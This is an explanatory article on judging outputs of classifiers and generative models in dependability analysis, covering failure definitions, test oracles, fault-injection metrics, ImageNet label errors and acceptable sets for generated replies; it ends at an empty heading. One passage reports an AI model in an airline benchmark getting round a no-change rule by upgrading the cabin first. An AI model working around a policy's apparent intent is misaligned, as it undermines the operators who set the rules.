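# Distinguishing correct from incorrect outputs of classifiers and generative models in dependability analysis

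## What a dependability analysis counts, and who decides that a failure has occurred

Dependability is a system's ability to deliver service that its users can justifiably trust. Engineers assess it for telephone networks, air traffic control and hospital records, and now for machine-learning models. A dependability analysis estimates how often and how badly a system fails, so that somebody can decide whether the failures are rare and mild enough to accept. The estimate starts from a count of failures, which requires judging every output as correct or incorrect.

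How hard it is to reach that verdict depends a good deal on the kind of model. A *classifier* scores each label in a fixed list and outputs the one with the highest score. A *generative model* produces open-ended output, such as a text or an image. A typical text model scores every word-piece in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text so far and repeats. Many such models pick partly at random, so the same request can produce different texts.

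An airline's support desk might use a classifier to send each incoming message to one of five queues (refunds, booking changes, baggage, check-in, and everything else) and a generative model to write the reply. If a customer asks how long she has to claim a refund for a cancelled flight, anyone who knows the desk can name the right queue before the classifier runs. But many different replies would be acceptable, such as "You have 30 days" or a longer message with an apology and a link to the claim form. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces can produce about 10^235 different sequences of fifty pieces, and although nearly all are gibberish, the acceptable ones are still far too many to list in advance.

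### Function, specification and failure

The usual vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system's *function* is what people intend it to do, and its *functional specification* describes that function. Its *service* is its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is *correct* when it implements the function, and a *failure* is the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, wording that allows for dispute about causes too.

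In dependability analysis, a failure is an event, an error is a state and a fault is a cause. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) instead follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so the error comes before the fault. Machine-learning researchers use "error" in a third sense when they call a classifier's share of wrong labels its "error rate". It is therefore safer to call a bad label or reply a "wrong output".

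The 2004 definition of failure applies to AI with little difficulty. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, adopt it and count both semantically incorrect text and a service that users cannot reach as failures. They put a classifier's wrong inference and a language model's hallucination (a fluent but false statement) in the same category, incorrect outputs. The definition is sound, but it does not provide a way to recognise a hallucination.

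### From a flipped bit to a wrong reply

Suppose the airline keeps its refund policy as text in a computer's memory, and the desk's software sends that text to the generative model along with each message. One line gives customers 30 days to claim. In the usual text encoding, the digit 3 is 00110011 and the digit 7 is 00110111, so they differ in a single bit. The fault occurs when a stray particle strikes the memory and flips that bit. The line now reads "70 days", and the altered text is an error in the system's state.

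For an hour customers ask only about baggage, so the line affects no replies and nothing has failed yet. Then a customer asks about refunds, and the model copies the deadline it received into a reply that gives the customer 70 days. This is a failure because the error has reached the boundary between the system and its user.

The chain could have stopped earlier. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never become failures. The first is that the system may contain redundancy, such as memory that stores extra bits and uses them to correct a flipped one. The second is that the system may never use the erroneous part of its state, or may overwrite it before using it. That would happen here if the software reloaded the policy file before anyone asked about refunds. The effect of a flipped bit in one of the model's own weights, the numbers set during training, is harder to trace.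 In the common 32-bit format, a weight of 0.5 changes by about 0.00000006 if its lowest bit flips, and jumps to about 1.7 × 10^38 if the top bit of its exponent flips. The smaller change very probably won't alter the reply. Researchers who inject such faults have to sort the outcomes.

Which system failed when the customer read "70 days" depends on which system the analyst is considering. The generative model, taken alone, passed on the policy it received, but the desk's software, taken together with its memory, gave a wrong answer. In the opening chapter of *Structure for Dependability* (2006), edited by Besnard, Gacek and Jones, Jones and Randell point out that what the software encounters as a hardware fault is a failure of the hardware. Similarly, if a human agent reads each reply before it goes out, the software's failure is only a fault for the whole desk, and the agent may catch it.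 Jones and Randell attribute most confusion in such discussions to people talking about different systems without noticing. An analyst who counts wrong drafts and one who counts wrong messages sent will report different numbers for the same desk, and both can be right.

### When the specification is at fault

The promise of 70 days contradicts the written policy, so anyone who has the policy can identify the failure. Avižienis and colleagues describe another kind of failure, in which the service complies with the specification but the specification did not adequately describe the function. For this reason, they define failure by the function rather than the specification. The specification may omit something, or contain a misreading, an unwarranted assumption or a typing mistake, and people may notice only afterwards, from the consequences. Failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

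This route matters for classifiers, since the airline may have drawn up a poor list of queues. It matters more for generative models, because so much of their function is unwritten. Jones and Randell contrast a bookcase, which a joiner can interpret in a fairly narrow range of ways, with an airline reservation system, which could be any of a huge class of things. They add that part of a specification may exist only in the minds of users or owners. An instruction to write accurate, polite replies that follow company policy is such a specification. The model can produce replies that the instruction's author never imagined, and its wording does not determine whether they are acceptable.

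Anthropic ran into such a case when testing Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays an airline's service agent. In one scenario, which The Decoder described, a customer with a Basic Economy ticket wants to change a flight. The policy doesn't allow this, so the expected answer was a refusal. The model proposed upgrading the cabin first, which the policy permits on any booking, and then changing the flight under the rules for the better cabin. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

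Whether the workaround was a failure depends on what the rule was for. If the airline wants Basic Economy bookings to stay fixed, the model complied with the specification but still failed, and the fault lies in the wording of the policy. If the airline wants its agents to help customers by any means the rules allow, the answer was correct and the scoring was wrong. Anthropic leaned towards the second view, calling the workaround "insightful (and legitimate)" in its launch announcement, as quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). But Anthropic also reported, in an extract quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated more explicitly that it was meant to block every path to a change. That result fits the diagnosis of a specification fault rather well. It does not show what the original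 policy was for, and because the airline is simulated, only the benchmark's designers could answer that.

### Systems come in threes

Brian Randell, who co-wrote the 2004 taxonomy, has given the most general account of who decides that a failure has occurred. "Systems come in threes", Randell (2008) writes in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*: the system itself, its environment, and a *judgemental system* that determines whether the system's activity or inactivity counts as a failure. He relies on a judge because listing all the possible failures of a complex system beforehand is normally impracticable, and the specification, if there is one, is often part of the problem. "Judgemental system" is a deliberately broad term that covers an electronic circuit that detects failures as they happen, a person with a copy of the specification, and a court of enquiry that meets long after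 the event. Judgemental systems may disagree with one another, change their verdicts over time, and themselves fail in the judgement of a higher one.

Under an earlier formulation, a wrong reply can be a failure even if nobody notices it, so failure is not just a matter of opinion. According to *Facing Up to Faults* (Randell, 2004), a system fails if some other system makes, "or could in principle have made", the judgement that it failed. The unnoticed promise of 70 days is therefore a failure, although it is missing from the count.

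In a dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, several parties judged the same reply. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on the airline's website. Its reply suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Airline employees later told him that the company did not allow this, and the case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Christopher Rivers decided it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the airline admitted that the information was "misleading" but resisted the refund because the reply also linked to the correct rules. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's accuracy and awarded $650.88 in damages, as CTV News reported in *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

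The customer was the first to judge the reply, and he wrongly accepted it. *Program Specification* (Morgan, 2020), a message to an engineers' mailing list, quotes Randell's later remark that the environment is sometimes also the judgemental system, as the customer was here. The airline's defence depended partly on whether to judge the sentence alone or together with the page it linked to, and an analyst of generated text has to make the same choice. The tribunal, however, was deciding negligence, which is a different question from the analyst's because a company can take reasonable care and still send out a wrong reply. The case is evidence about judging rather than about generative models because, as the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution*, the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

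Sommerville (2011), in *System Dependability*, goes further than Randell and argues that nobody can decide objectively whether a complex system has failed. Specifications simplify too much, and users do not read them. One group of users may want behaviour that another group finds unacceptable. Whether observers judge that a system has failed depends on their expectations, knowledge, role, situation and authority. Sommerville's argument is about large business systems with many kinds of user. He exempts control systems and work that closely follows set procedures, such as air traffic management, for which engineers can write a definitive specification.

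By that division, the airline's classifier is close to the control systems, at least for messages that plainly belong in one queue. The reply writer belongs with the business systems, because a generous reading of the refund rules may please the customer and alarm the finance department. Sommerville's argument implies that a failure count is always relative to a judge. Two analysts can still get the same count from the same replies if the airline names the judge and writes down a failure criterion (the rule for what counts as a failure) before testing begins. When the parties cannot agree on a judge, Jones and Randell suggest an appeal to some superior system, as in a hierarchy of courts. If no such system exists, the only outcomes they see are agreement, arbitration, force or an unresolved dispute.

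### The tester's oracle

Software testers use the term *oracle* for whoever or whatever decides whether an output is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. The oracle problem is the challenge of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be incorrect. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Automation has made the problem more acute because tools can generate many test inputs, but the program's behaviour on each one still has to be judged. Where no specification or other document provides a basis for that judgement, a human tester has to rely on informal expectations and knowledge of the field, and the tester's time becomes the bottleneck.

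An oracle is the judgemental system in a test, and it can fail in two ways. Barr and colleagues define these failures using a hypothetical oracle, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in the most trivial cases. G(a) means that behaviour a is truly correct, and D(a) means that the real oracle accepts a. The real oracle is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), meaning everything it accepts is correct. It is *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), meaning it accepts everything correct. An unsound oracle accepts some wrong replies, and an incomplete one rejects some correct ones. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these mistakes misses and false alarms. Misses make the airline's count of failures too low, and false alarms make it too high. The two can cancel out, leaving a plausible total that includes correct replies and omits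 wrong ones.

In the same formal treatment, an oracle is a partial function, so it may give neither "true" nor "false" for some behaviours. At the airline's desk, comparing the chosen queue with the correct one gives a verdict on every message whose correct queue somebody has recorded. A program that checks replies for the refund deadline gives a verdict on the promise of 70 days but not on a reply about a lost suitcase.

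## Judging a classifier's output

Classifiers are the easiest models to judge because someone has already designated one label from a fixed list as correct for each test input, and the tester only has to check whether the classifier gave that label. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) states this rule formally: a test fails if f(x) ≠ O(x), where f(x) is the label the network predicts for input x and O(x) is the label the oracle gives as correct. Once the correct labels are set, a computer can check a million outputs without anyone having to interpret wording or intentions.

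Obtaining O is the hard part. If the airline had a program that could determine the right queue for every message, it would use that program instead of training a classifier. Testers therefore ask people to label a sample of inputs in advance, and they keep that sample out of training. The recorded answer is called the *true label*, although it may be wrong.

Outside that sample, testers have to reuse existing labels, commonly by altering a labelled image slightly and assuming that the label still applies. Dunn and colleagues used a generative model to make larger changes to features such as shape, position and colour. In their earlier experiments, human participants judged that the label still fitted about 80% of the resulting images. That is good enough for finding faults, which was the aim, but would be poor for estimating a failure rate, since the assumed label might be wrong for one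 image in five.

### The true label and the fault-free run

Fault-injection experiments add another standard of comparison. A researcher runs the classifier on an input, injects a fault such as a flipped bit, and runs it again on the same input. She can compare the second label with the true label to see whether the output is right, or with the label from the fault-free run (also called the golden run) to see whether the fault changed it. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same label every time, so she can attribute any change to the fault.

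It is easy to confuse the two comparisons, and they can give quite different numbers. Suppose the airline tests its classifier on 1,000 messages, with and without one particular fault:

| Fault-free run | Run with the fault | Messages | Label changed? | Newly wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 880 | No | No |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Wrong, same label | 85 | No | No |
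| Wrong | Wrong, different label | 10 | Yes | No |

The classifier labels 900 messages correctly without the fault and 885 with it, so accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points. The fault changes the labels of 35 messages, or 3.5%: 20 (2.0% of all messages) go from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right, and 10 from one wrong label to another. Accuracy falls by less than 2.0 points because the 5 corrections offset some of the new mistakes, while the share of changed labels is higher because it counts all three groups. An analyst who wants to know how often the fault makes a correct label wrong should report the 2.0%, which requires both the true labels and the fault-free run.

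The same arithmetic arises when a company replaces one model with another. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a *negative flip* if the old model labelled it correctly and the new one does not, and a *positive flip* if the reverse happens. Their negative flip rate is

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1(new label ≠ true label and old label = true label),

where the sum runs over N test inputs and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With the fault-free run as the old model and the faulty run as the new one, the airline's negative flip rate is 2.0% and its positive flip rate is 0.5%. The fall in accuracy is always the difference between the two.

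Accuracy can stay the same while many outputs change. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are right answers becoming wrong and half are the reverse, replacing one classifier with the other makes 5.2% of outputs newly wrong without changing the accuracy. No hardware fault was involved, but a fault could also make correct outputs wrong while accuracy stays the same.

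Sometimes researchers can compare a faulty run only with a fault-free one, because they don't have the true labels. Michael Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, flipped bits in networks that classify traffic signs and everyday objects. They had true labels for the traffic signs, but the objects came from the test images of ImageNet, a large public collection whose organisers keep the test labels secret. For one traffic-sign network they tried both comparisons, and they note that the accuracies look better against the fault-free run. This is because a network that is right about 96% of the time scores 96% against the true labels before any fault occurs, but 100% against itself. In the airline's case, the fault-free classifier is only 90% accurate, and the faulty one agrees with it on 96.5% of messages. A reader who mistook that agreement for accuracy would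 think the fault had improved the classifier.

The terms in published studies don't always make clear which comparison the researchers made. *HarDNN* (2020) counts a mismatch when the network's label differs from the one in the dataset, but calls a fault masked when it leaves the top label unchanged. These two rules conflict for the 85 messages that keep the same wrong label, unless the researchers test only inputs that the fault-free network classifies correctly. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) reserves "masked" for faults that leave even the confidence scores unchanged. A fault that changes the scores but not the label causes a "safe" silent data corruption (SDC), and one that changes the label causes a "critical" SDC. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) sorts outcomes into much the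 same three categories, also by comparing them with the fault-free run. If a fault lowered the classifier's confidence in "refunds" from 0.70 to 0.69, *HarDNN* would count it as masked, and the 2024 study would count it as a safe SDC.

The 2024 study also reports how far accuracy falls relative to its fault-free value, which for the airline is 1.5/90, or about 1.7%. Reporting both kinds of measure makes sense because, as *Thales* (2022) points out, an SDC rate measures how often faults affect the output but is a poor guide to how bad the classifier becomes when they do. Research on language models has the same problem. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), some studies count changed outputs and others count correct outputs that became incorrect.

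### Four definitions of a corrupted label

Much of this vocabulary comes from a 2017 paper by Li, Hari and colleagues, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They simulated faults in the specialised chips that run image classifiers, injecting one fault per run and 3,000 for each storage element studied. For ordinary programs, engineers usually compare the faulty and fault-free outputs bit by bit and count any difference as a silent data corruption (SDC). Li and colleagues judged this misleading for classifiers, which output a ranked list of labels with confidence scores, because a fault may alter the last digit of a score without changing the ranking.

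Their measurements on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 labels, support that judgement. Of the faults they injected into the network's first layer, 19.4% changed at least one bit at the end of the last layer, compared with 1.6% of faults in the fifth layer. On average, only about 5.5% of the faults that reached the end of the last layer affected the final ranking, so a bit-by-bit comparison would have raised mostly false alarms.

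Li and colleagues replaced it with four definitions:

- *SDC-1*: the top label differs from the top label of the fault-free run.
- *SDC-5*: the top label is not among the top five labels of the fault-free run.
- *SDC-10%*: the confidence score of the top label differs by more than 10% from its fault-free value.
- *SDC-20%*: the same, with a threshold of 20%.

Suppose the airline's classifier gives "refunds" a score of 0.70 without the fault and 0.60 with it, and "refunds" remains the top label. The score has fallen by 14%, so this is an SDC-10% but none of the others. If two queues were nearly tied at 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny disturbance could swap them and cause an SDC-1 while barely changing the scores. An SDC-5 is impossible here because there are only five queues, so every label is always in the top five.

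The number of labels also matters in the 2017 results. The three networks that chose among 1,000 labels each had nearly the same SDC probability under all four definitions, but ConvNet, which had ten labels, had quite different ones. Li and colleagues explain that when a fault displaces the top label in a list of 1,000, the new top label probably comes from outside the old top five and has a score more than 20% away from the old top score. In a list of ten, the new top label is quite likely to have been in the top five already.

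A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a fault scrambled the scores so badly that every other label was equally likely to come out on top. With 1,000 labels, the probability that the new top label was one of the other four in the original top five would be 4/999, or 0.4%. With ten labels, it would be 4/9, or 44%. SDC-5 would therefore count nearly every label change when there are 1,000 labels, but only a little over half when there are ten. ConvNet's scores were also more sensitive to faults, so SDC-10% and SDC-20% were relatively common. Li and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to ConvNet's small number of outputs.

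The experiment can't isolate the effect of list length because ConvNet, the only network with a short list, was also shallower than the others and lacked the normalisation layers that damped the effect of faults in two of the larger networks. The argument about SDC-5 still holds because it relies mostly on counting, but the explanation for the confidence scores is more tentative.

Li and colleagues used SDC-1 for the rest of their work, including when they converted SDC probabilities to a hardware failure rate. They called it the most critical of the four definitions because other software normally acts on the top label, and they kept it in a 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. Their example is a self-driving car that correctly identifies a truck until a fault changes the label to "bird". The fault-free label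 is also the true one in that example, but none of the four definitions mentions the true label. If the car had mislabelled the truck as a bird and a fault had changed the label to "truck", SDC-1 would count the correction as a corruption.

### When the true label is wrong

Comparing a prediction with its label gives the right verdict only if the label is correct. Researchers have checked label correctness most thoroughly for ImageNet. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, which researchers generally use as a test set because their labels are public. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class and asked people whether the class was present in each picture.

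*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways this procedure goes wrong. Many pictures show several equally prominent objects, but the label names only one. People who see a single proposed label may accept it even though another class fits better, as when a feather boa was labelled "quill". And a few classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

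They relabelled the validation images with proposals from a range of image models. They kept the original label where all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers discarded the 3,163 images left with none. A prediction now counted as correct if it matched any of the image's labels. By this standard, the original ImageNet labels, against which models had previously been scored, were correct only 90.02% of the time, while the two best individual models were correct slightly more often, at about 90.5%.

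They also analysed pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked at random among the valid labels would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. The models had apparently learned which of several correct labels the labelling procedure tended to record, and this raised their accuracy as it is usually measured.

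Test sets other than ImageNet also contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and for most of the test sets five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. The estimates were 0.15% for handwritten digits, 2.9% for film reviews, 5.8% for ImageNet and about 10% for quick sketches. A closer review of ImageNet by experts, who also sampled images that the algorithm had not flagged, raised its estimate to nearly 20%.

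That last figure counts several situations as "wrong". Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that the crowdworkers rejected, 1,428 had a clear replacement. A majority saw both the original label and the alternative in 597 images and neither in 293, and there was no majority for the other 598. The experts found fault with 16% of the unflagged images, but more than half of those fitted two labels. The share of labels that are simply false, with one obvious correction, is therefore well below 20%.

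When a label is wrong, comparing the classifier's output with it raises a false alarm if the classifier is right, and misses a wrong output if the classifier has learned the same mistake as the labellers. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) looked for false alarms in *When does dough become a bagel?* They had five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes made by a large image model that was 96.3% accurate on a subset of ImageNet with several permitted labels per image. The title comes from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which the dataset called "dough" and the model called "bagel". In another case, the reviewers confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying a bridge in the background and looking up taxis in that city.

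After discussion, the panel no longer counted 298 of the 676 cases (44%) as mistakes, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. Vasudevan and colleagues say that nearly half of the mistakes were not mistakes at all, which is slightly too strong because the 298 include cases that the panel could only call unclear. They reviewed only the apparent mistakes, so they could not find images on which the model had agreed with a wrong label, and a review of that kind can hardly lower a model's score. The review still confirmed 378 mistakes, about 40% of which were "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong.

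*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and most complete check, in which seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Earlier projects estimated that between 11% and 21.6% of the images have several labels. Much of that gap comes from the instructions given to annotators. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but the answers depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they limited the task to objects that a person notices immediately.

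Their results also show that misses and false alarms can cancel out, leaving the number of failures almost unchanged even when the set of outputs counted as failures changes considerably. On images with at least one valid label, the accuracy of EVA-02, the strongest model they tested, was 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones. The published counts imply that about 1,400 of its outputs, on images where the old label was invalid, were marked wrong under the old labels and right under the new ones. Because the total barely changed, about as many or more must have gone from right to wrong.

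General-purpose models that accept both text and images gained more from the new labels, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute this to such models depending less on ImageNet's own training labels, whose quirks the specialised classifiers have learned. That seems plausible, but annotators could see suggestions from models of this kind in a later round of checking, and the researchers acknowledge that suggestions may influence people. The suggestions were still useful. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, annotators revisited images on which they and GPT-4o had disagreed. In about half the cases, they adopted the model's label or added it to their own.

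For the airline, label errors would not affect the table's 3.5% figure for changed labels, because that comparison doesn't use the true label. They could affect both the 1.5-point fall in accuracy and the 2.0% of newly wrong outputs. If a clerk had recorded the wrong queue for a message and the fault happened to change the classifier's output from that queue to the right one, the analyst would count an improvement as a failure.

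### When people disagree about the label

Better checking can correct clerical errors, but it helps less when competent people disagree about the same input. The experts in Northcutt and colleagues' review spent over a minute on each image and looked up unfamiliar classes, yet at first they agreed on only 77% of the images. They settled the rest by discussion, which doesn't show that another group would have chosen the same labels.

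CIFAR-10 is a simpler dataset, and the extent of human disagreement about its test images is known in detail. Its images are 32 pixels square and show ten kinds of thing, such as cats, dogs and trucks. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) reports 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image, which give each image a distribution of answers instead of a single label. The number of images that count as disputed depends on the threshold used. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) cites an analysis that found high disagreement on around 30% of the images, but itself selects only 886 as the most disputed.

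Annotators can disagree for different reasons. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) treats CIFAR-10 as an objective task and the labelling of facial expressions as a subjective one. Whoever took a blurred picture of a cat could confirm that it shows a cat, even if half the annotators answer "dog". With a facial expression, there may be no better authority than the people looking at it. Medical images can be hard for another reason. A photograph of a skin lesion may support several plausible diagnoses, and although further examination of the patient might settle the matter, the classifier has only the photograph. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) therefore does not treat the majority diagnosis as the only correct one.

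Annotators also disagree with their own earlier labels. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test set of images of discarded computer hardware, one annotator saw 500 images twice, about 200 tasks apart, and chose the same class for 84.0% of them. The test set deliberately includes many disputed images, so this figure is pessimistic. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the annotator whose labels served as the reference for a set of outdoor camera frames relabelled 232 of them after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most of the changes were small. Among frames that received a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one step on the scale, and 89% stayed on the same side of a division into good and poor.

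A failure criterion that required the exact class would be close to useless there, since the annotator would fail it about half the time. A criterion based only on "good" or "poor" would be much more stable. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* recommends choosing how fine the labels are based on how well people agree on them, and reporting exact accuracy alongside the coarser measures. An analyst could do the same with the airline's queues if refunds and booking changes were hard to tell apart and the same team handled both.

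Suppose a customer writes, "My flight was cancelled. Can you put me on a later one, or do I get my money back?" The airline could record "refunds" as the only correct queue, accept "booking changes" as well, or drop the message from the test. Each rule has a precedent. The original ImageNet labels allow one answer, Volkov and colleagues accept any label in the set, and Northcutt and colleagues leave out images without an agreed single label when they calculate corrected accuracy. If 30 of the 100 messages that the fault-free classifier got wrong were of this kind, and it had chosen the other reasonable queue each time, accepting both would raise its accuracy from 90% to 93% without any change to the classifier. Once the airline has picked a rule, it can judge every output mechanically, but it still won't know which queue this customer needed.

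## Defining what counts as correct for a generated output

An airline that accepts either "refunds" or "booking changes" for such a message is already checking whether the output belongs to a set of acceptable labels. Generated replies need the same kind of check, but with far larger sets. The *acceptable set* A(x, c) contains every output that would count as correct for request x in context c, so an output y is correct when y ∈ A(x, c). The usual rule for a classifier is the special case in which the set holds a single label.

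*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of learning on the rule that any answer in a set of correct answers counts as correct. Its examples are a theorem with many valid proofs, a specification that many programs meet, and a chess position with several winning moves. The paper defines a model's error as Pr[g(x) ∉ h\*(x)], the probability that its answer g(x) to a random input x is outside the set of correct answers h\*(x). A failure rate for generated text has the same form, but the analyst has to determine which outputs belong in the set.

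### A large set with a disputed edge

The set of acceptable outputs can be large even for a very simple request. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used a language model to generate 100 one-line responses that a tutor might give to a student who has just solved a problem correctly. Each turned out to have a first sentence confirming the solution and a second asking what to do next, so pairing every first sentence with every second gave 10,000 different responses. By the same arithmetic, an airline reply with five sentences, each with 100 interchangeable wordings, would have ten billion acceptable versions.

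Testers therefore usually know only a few members of the set. Even with short factual answers, a mismatch may only mean that a valid answer was missing from the list of accepted ones, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Collecting more examples doesn't necessarily help. Hanneke and colleagues construct a case with three labels in which, under all but one of the possible rules, label 1 is correct for every input, along with either 2 or 3. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the examples never include label 1, no number of them will show which kind of rule applies, whereas a single yes-or-no verdict on label 1 settles it. Similarly, a thousand good replies from the airline's archive, none of which offers a voucher, leave it open whether offering one is acceptable. The refunds manager could answer that in a minute. (The theorems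 concern learning rather than testing, and most of them assume a fixed limit on the number of correct answers, which free text may not have.)

A tester also cannot fill the gaps by accepting any reply that looks similar to a known good one. "You are entitled to a refund" and "We owe you your money back" mean much the same, but they share only one of their eleven distinct words. Adding "not" to the first sentence reverses its meaning, yet the two versions share six of seven words.

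Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, tested how well similar wording indicates similar meaning. Eleven people judged whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. A measure based on shared vocabulary correlated at 0.63 with the majority's judgement, but at only 0.25 for questions with one right answer. Language models instructed on which differences matter for each kind of task reached 0.90 to 0.94. The study was small, with 15 pairs per kind of task, and it asked whether responses differed rather than whether they were correct. Still, a measure that is poor at detecting differences in meaning is unlikely to be reliable for identifying correct answers.

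The set also changes with the context. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the unfinished sentence "She lost it and was completely out of...", for which "her mind" is valid and "his mind" is an error. The reverse is true if the sentence begins with "He". They define correctness using only the prompt and the response, but acknowledge that some errors depend on context found in neither. Much of the airline's context is missing from both. For example, "You have 30 days" is correct until the airline shortens the limit to 14, and perhaps wrong for a customer who bought her ticket through an agent. The analyst should therefore store the policy in force and the ticket details with each reply so that others can check the verdict later.

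People can disagree about whether a borderline output is correct, as with the Basic Economy customer whose flight the model changed by upgrading the cabin first. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a Princeton University leaderboard, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier version of that benchmark. Some are plain mistakes, such as wrong passenger details, but others concern what the airline would accept. The companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, mentions answer keys that require cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling, and task descriptions too vague to have a definite answer. These problems arose in a simulated airline with a written policy and few tasks, so a real support desk should expect disputes too.

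### How far the task pins down the set

Some tasks leave much less room than others for dispute about whether an output is correct. The table below lists common tasks in rough order of how much room they leave, with examples of what an airline might ask a model to do.

| Task | Example | What settles most cases | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick one of five queues | The list of options | Messages that fit two options |
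| Numerical answer | Calculate the refund on a fare | The value, within a tolerance | Rounding and units |
| Code | Write a program that calculates refunds | How the program behaves | Behaviour on untested inputs |
| Translation | Put the refund policy into French | The meaning of the original | Tone and near-synonyms |
| Summary | Shorten a complaint to three sentences | The facts in the complaint | Which points matter most |
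| Open advice | Advise a customer whether to rebook | The facts behind the advice | How to weigh her interests |
| Image or video | Show a plane at the gate at sunset | The objects that the request names | Style, composition and, in video, natural movement |

The number of correct outputs matters less than whether someone can check a given one. Infinitely many programs calculate a refund correctly, but a tester can check any one of them by running it. Jain and colleagues make a similar distinction in their eight kinds of task, which range from questions with one verifiable answer to requests for advice. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers, all easy to check, while "What is a good Mother's day gift?" has many that nobody can verify. The eight kinds also include random choices, such as rolling an imaginary die. Any number from one to six is acceptable, but a model that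 always answers "four" is not choosing randomly, and judging a single output would not reveal this.

How clearly an output can be judged correct depends more on the task than on the type of model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) notes that a classifier is formally a generative model whose possible outputs are the classes. If the airline asks a language model to pick a queue, it can judge the answer exactly as it judges the classifier's. An image generator asked for a red square on a white background is easier to judge than a language model asked for career advice. A classifier's output can also be hard to judge, because people disagree about whether a message is "rude" or "polite" just as they disagree about how to label facial expressions.

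Benchmark designers tend to favour clear-cut criteria for correctness. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular language model benchmarks and found that nine score answers simply as right or wrong, using methods such as multiple choice, comparison with a known solution, or software tests. A high score on those nine is fairly weak evidence of how often the airline's replies would be acceptable, since most of the benchmarks don't involve judging acceptability.

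### Writing the failure criterion

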